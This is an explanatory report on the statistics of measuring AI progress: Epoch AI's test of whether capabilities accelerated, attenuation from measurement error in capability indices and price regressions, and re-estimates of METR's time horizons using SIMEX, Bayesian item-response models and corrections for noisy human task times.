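Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The paper tested each curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML. It fitted the curve to the earliest models, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test.

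Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. A single straight line was best for WeirdML, but that index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. These measures also overlap, since both the ECI and the mathematics index include FrontierMath.

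The analysts fitted every curve by unweighted least squares, which treats the values as exact. Independent errors in the values add the same amount to every curve's average squared prediction error, so they don't bias the test towards any curve, but they do make good and bad curves harder to tell apart. For example, if two curves miss the true values by 1 and 2 points, errors of 1.5 points make them appear to miss by 1.8 and 2.5 points.

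Epoch AI's data from September 2026 support the same conclusion. The slope is 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning record-holders and 14.2 for reasoning ones. If the published errors are independent, the slopes have standard errors of 1.5 and 0.8, and the difference of 7.8 points is 4.6 times its own standard error. A mistake in the distance between the two fixed models would not affect the ratio of the slopes. The conclusion also held when Epoch AI used main releases instead of record-holders, so selection is unlikely to have produced it. However, the analysts defined the two groups after seeing the results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 4.6 standard errors would suggest. Measurement noise is still a poor explanation for a change this large, although benchmarks that suit reasoning models particularly well could account for some of it.

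### When capability is the explanatory variable

Release dates are known almost exactly. Researchers who use capability to explain something else, such as prices or sales, have a different problem, because error in an explanatory variable biases the slope toward zero even when it is independent. Suppose an outcome y depends on true capability C, but the analyst has only a measurement W:

y = α + βC + u

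W = C + e

If the error e is unrelated to C and u, it adds nothing to the covariance between W and y, which remains β × var(C). But it adds to the variance of W. The fitted slope is the covariance divided by that variance:

fitted slope = β × var(C) / (var(C) + var(e))

The fraction, called the attenuation factor, equals the reliability of the measurement. If a quarter of the variance in measured capability is error, the slope is 25% too small. Adding more data makes the slope estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

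Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used this formula to check their estimate of how strongly capability affects a model's market share. Capability had a standard deviation of 0.81 across models and an average measurement error of 0.11, which gives a reliability of 0.98. But their analysis compares models from the same developer and controls for other characteristics, which leaves a standard deviation of only 0.45. This lowers reliability to 0.93, so attenuation is at most 7%. Control variables generally make attenuation worse because they remove real differences in capability but not the measurement errors.

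The 7% limit depends on the accuracy of the estimated errors. If the true errors were twice as large, their share of the variance would rise from 7% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used another capability index as an instrument, keeping only the variation in capability that the other index could predict. This removes the attenuation if the two indices have unrelated errors. The estimate rose only from 2.74 to 2.78. In a stricter version, which used a score from agent benchmarks as the instrument, it rose by 8%. Both results suggest that attenuation is small in their data.

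### Two corrections and a price index

Zhu had less reassuring results when measuring how fast AI prices fall. Most models keep their price after release, so tracking individual models shows a decline of only about 7% a year. Buyers gain mainly because new models offer more capability for a similar price. Zhu therefore regressed the logarithm of price on capability and month to measure how prices change at constant capability. Average prices rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, so the whole decline at constant capability comes from the rise in capability multiplied by the price gradient (the amount by which price increases with capability), and anything that changes the gradient changes the result.

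Zhu compared three treatments of the errors in capability. The simplest uses the point estimates as if they were exact.

Plausible values are random draws from each model's posterior distribution. Zhu drew 20 values per model, ran the whole analysis once with each set, and averaged the 20 results. The final interval includes the variation between them. Zhu drew the values from benchmark scores alone, so the randomness in each draw is unrelated to price and shrinks the gradient as measurement error would. Here it reduced the gradient to 61% of its value with the point estimates. Drawing capabilities from a statistical model that includes prices would avoid this. When capability is the outcome, as in Epoch AI's trend, random draws add noise but do not bias the slope.

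Regression calibration replaces each estimate with the expected value of the model's true capability, using the partial pooling formula. Models are grouped by the month they entered the market, and Zhu estimates the variance of true capability around the group average at 0.275. An estimate with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from that average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps 22%.

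Zhu also ran every version without six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. These six behaved differently for models released at different times, which can happen when test questions leak into training data. The table shows the annual decline in log price, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment | All ten linking benchmarks | Six suspect ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
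| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The estimates range from a fall of 29% a year to one of 59%, and Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right. The results also suggest that the errors are not of the simple kind assumed in the attenuation formula. Regression calibration should undo attenuation and so give a steeper gradient than the point estimates do, but the typical gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.82. A possible reason is that the least precisely measured models tend to be weak and are probably cheap. Calibration raises their estimated capability toward the average while their prices stay low, so capability appears to be worth less.

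Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998) or the average gain in capability. But it changed the distances between models, and the gradient based on the point estimates fell by about half.

A trend depends on the distances between models' capabilities as well as their ranking. Suppose five models released a year apart have capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one scale, and 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.5 on another. The rankings are identical, but progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second. Analysts who doubt some of the benchmarks behind an index should therefore refit the trend without them and compare the slopes, since an unchanged ranking is weak evidence that the trend will hold.

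## METR's time horizons re-estimated with measurement error

METR's time horizons come from a regression whose explanatory variable contains error. METR measures how long people take to complete each task in its suite, then estimates how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The human times are noisy, and some are estimates rather than measurements. Since January 2026, METR staff and several outside analysts have tested how much this error and METR's methodological choices affect the results.

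### From attempts to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity work that a program can score. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, which take people from about a second to at most 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used experts' estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

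Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to that model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty similar tasks don't dominate the fit. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

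80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the fitted 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of 0.59. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 98% | 91% | 81% | 56% | 37% |

Even on the longest tasks in the suite, the model should succeed more than a third of the time, so the data provide little information about the lower part of the curve.

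METR calculates intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### How precise are the horizons?

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original time horizons paper, warned in a January 2026 METR note that many readers overstate how precise the estimates are. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks.

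The intervals are widest for the best models because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range from 1 to 4 hours, where the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. The January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and removed some flawed tasks. It also made recent progress look faster. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated from the new estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019.

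The larger suite was soon too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A success rate near 50% on 19 tasks can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. With a curve this shallow, raising the success rate at 12 hours from 50% to 60% without changing β would double the horizon to 24 hours.

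In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, points out that this version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April, so the chart understates the launched model's capability. METR published another update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that the exponential trend continues.

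### A mistake in the fit and other possible curves

Barry's March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, examines the statistical choices behind the horizons. METR had just corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve too shallow. The mistake had raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models, and correcting it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

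A small error in the slope can have this effect because the curve pivots around the tasks in the middle of the suite. In the fit above, the success rate on 4-hour tasks is 66%. If that point stays fixed and the slope becomes 15% shallower, the 50% horizon rises from 12 to 14.5 hours and the 80% horizon falls from 1 hour 10 minutes to 56 minutes.

Failures on very short tasks also make the curve shallower. Under the logistic model, a strong AI model should pass these tasks almost every time, so an occasional careless failure has a large influence on the fit. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

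Barry tried about ten alternatives, including a reliability ceiling of 99.5%, curves with thicker tails and curves with no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

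The choice of tasks affected the estimate as much as any of the statistical choices did. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry considered the high scores legitimate.

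### Noise in the human times

METR's intervals leave out the noise in the human times. Barry estimated this noise from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks that had both an expert's estimate and real timings. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. On the natural log scale, these correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05. Averaging three successful timings reduces the standard deviation from 0.78 to 0.45.

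Noise in the estimated task lengths flattens the fitted curve of success rate against task length, an effect called attenuation. This makes the 80% horizon too low and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon too high. The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be too high, since extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance.

The effect should be small over the whole suite and large at its upper end. If true lengths were spread evenly on a log scale and every recorded length were an expert's estimate, error would make up about 9% of the variance in recorded log lengths over the full range from one second to 30 hours, but more than half among tasks of 1 to 30 hours. In a comment on a forum post, Barry recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had real timings, so the assumption that every length is an estimate roughly holds for those tasks.

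As a simple check, Barry lowered every recorded length above 8 hours to 8 hours. This reduced recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

### SIMEX

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but an analyst who knows roughly how large they are can make them larger and watch what happens to the result. Barry's version has four steps:

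1. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much error variance as the data already contain.
2. Create 200 copies of the data with that much extra random error in the human times, and estimate the horizon from each copy. Repeat this for other values of λ.
3. Fit the curve: horizon with extra noise / observed horizon = exp(gλ). The number g describes how quickly noise raises or lowers the horizon.
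4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, which stands for data without any error. The corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−g).

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon falls 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies a g of 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by 57% on the fitted curve. The table shows the results for four kinds of curve. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes in Barry's note.

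| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The four curves agree much better after the correction. The curve with the shared slope changes least, presumably because its slope depends on every AI model's results, so noise in the longest tasks has little effect on it. Its uncorrected estimate was already close to the corrected ones, which is another reason to prefer it.

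Barry warns against relying too much on these numbers. SIMEX extrapolates from noisier data to cleaner data, where there are no observations to check it. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150% across simulations. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

The correction made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so it affects the trend as well as the latest values, though the effect on the trend is modest. For example, suppose 14 AI models come out at even intervals over two years, with horizons that double every 4.3 months. Lowering only the last horizon by 36% would lengthen the fitted doubling time to about 4.5 months.

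### Four trends that fit equally well

METR estimates the horizons first and fits the trend afterwards. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, instead estimated everything together with a Bayesian item response model in Stan:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

b = c + k × ln(human time) + the task's own deviation

As in earlier item response models, θ is capability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its slope. Capability follows a trend in release date. The last term in the second line allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, as they often do. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

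Moss fitted four shapes for the trend in capability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve to growth faster than exponential, and a power law to either faster or slower growth, depending on its exponent. The fourth shape levels off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well, judged by how well they should predict left-out results, but their forecasts differ. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI could automate coding.

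| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A short series cannot settle whether the growth rate is constant or rising. If the rate rose by one doubling a year, every year, the horizons at either end of a two-year series would be only a third of a doubling, or 26%, above the best straight line on a log scale. Four years after the series ended, the accelerating curve would be 12 doublings above that line, a factor of about 5,000.

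In a January note for METR, Kwa gives a similar warning about the AI Futures Project's model. Changing a single parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each further doubling is, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### The 80% horizon for a typical task and for a random one

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The argument depends on the difference between two meanings of "80% success". It can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

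Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are 3 units of log-odds easier than average and half are 3 units harder. If a model would pass a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time, it passes the easy ones 99% of the time and the hard ones 17% of the time, so its success rate on a random one-hour task is 58%. To reach 80% on random tasks, it would need a 97% success rate on tasks of average difficulty, so the tasks would have to be much shorter. The 50% time horizon is the same whether it is defined by average tasks or random ones, because the easy and hard tasks offset each other exactly.

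Moss's model gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR had computed the horizon for typical tasks, but that people who use AI care about the horizon for random ones.

METR staff replied in the comments that their method is closer to the random version. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so the curve follows the average success rate. In the example above, the success rate in METR's data for one-hour tasks would be about 58%. Moss conceded that he was wrong to describe METR's method as measuring typical tasks, but maintained that the method does not exactly match the random version either, because it never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

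METR's critics and staff now largely agree on how to define the time horizon, but their estimates still differ widely. For the latest model in Moss's analysis, probably Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the random-task definition, and found 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's, which is more than ten times Moss's random-task estimate.

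The likely reason is error in the recorded task lengths. If an expert estimates 8 hours for a task that really takes 2, AI models will succeed at it more often than its recorded length predicts. Moss's model treats that discrepancy as a real difference in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do and shortens the random-task horizon. Barry handled estimated and timed tasks separately and defined the horizon only for timed ones. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap, and wrote that modeling the human times from the public data would depend heavily on the priors.

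### Treating the human times as unknown

Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, added the missing layer to Moss's model and described it in a forum comment with a link to the code. In outline, a layer of this kind looks like this:

```
# log_true[k] is the unknown true human time of task k, in logs
log_timing[k, person] ~ StudentT(nu, log_true[k], sd_person)
log_estimate[k]       ~ Normal(log_true[k], sd_estimate)
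difficulty[k]         ~ Normal(c + d * log_true[k], sd_task)
```

The first two lines account for errors in the human times, separately from the real differences in difficulty in the last line. Korenblit compared three distributions for people's timings, using the raw data from METR's public files. The Student-t distribution predicted held-out timings best, ahead of the log-normal that Barry had used, because a few people take far longer or far less time than the rest. Korenblit first assumed a standard deviation of 0.8 for experts' estimates, then raised it to 1.25 because Barry recalled that only about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the timings, but the increase changed the results little.

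Korenblit also fitted a trend with one bend. The estimated bend was in early 2024, close to the breakpoint Ho and colleagues found in their capability scale. The bent line fitted only slightly better than the straight one, and Korenblit concluded that the evidence favoured a bend, but not clearly.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how uncertainty in human completion times affects the doubling time. It also covers failed human attempts, which METR ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Including the uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The horizons changed much more than the doubling time. If all the human times were wrong by a factor equal to the usual spread between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

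Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Kwa defends METR's decision to exclude these attempts by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. SIMEX lowered the horizons by a similar amount, so it is unclear whether a full correction would raise or lower the latest ones.

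### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. This might not be true even if human times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI models, to convert human time into difficulty.

In the re-estimate, task difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly in line with log human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates differ most from METR's for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. On held-out task families, the new point estimates were more accurate than the shared-slope logistic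 curve on all 12 measures tested, mainly because of models in that range.

The re-estimation model also allows the outcomes of repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. If attempts were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. An extra attempt at the same task therefore adds less information than METR's original formula assumes, though METR's bootstrap partly accounts for this by resampling whole tasks.

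The uneven scale has little effect on the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying capabilities instead of their horizons, rescaled to match METR's scale, the points were almost identical to METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996). They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason for the scale to stay nearly even beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks.

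### Doubling time, level and long-range forecast

The doubling time has changed least under re-estimation. Moss estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's figure of about 4 months for recent models. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor scales all the horizons equally and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

The level of any one horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more, but this matters less for forecasts than it may seem. If growth is exponential, lowering the horizon by some factor delays every later threshold by a fixed period:

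delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

An error in the doubling time instead adds up with every doubling. The next table shows how far various changes would move the forecasts, starting from a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 4.3 months and taking a month as 167 working hours. The last row uses Moss's forecasts.

| Change | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 36% lower, as in SIMEX | 3 months later | 3 months later |
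| Horizon lower by a factor of 2.3 | 5 months later | 5 months later |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 2 months later | 6 months later |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 10 months later | 39 months later |
| Quadratic trend instead of a straight line | 10 months earlier | 31 months earlier |

The gap between typical and random tasks is the largest disagreement about level. Moss says it shifts timelines by no more than about a year, but under the straight-line trend it puts the 80% forecasts for a one-month horizon 20 months apart, at February 2029 and October 2030.

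An error that grows with task length is the most serious threat to the doubling time estimate. In a note for METR, Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, which can't be tested with the public data: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look too short. Suppose recorded lengths are right at one hour but twice too long for tasks that truly take 30 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. A measured doubling time of 4.3 months in that range would then be 5.2 months. If the long tasks instead look too short because stronger people did them, true progress would be faster than measured.
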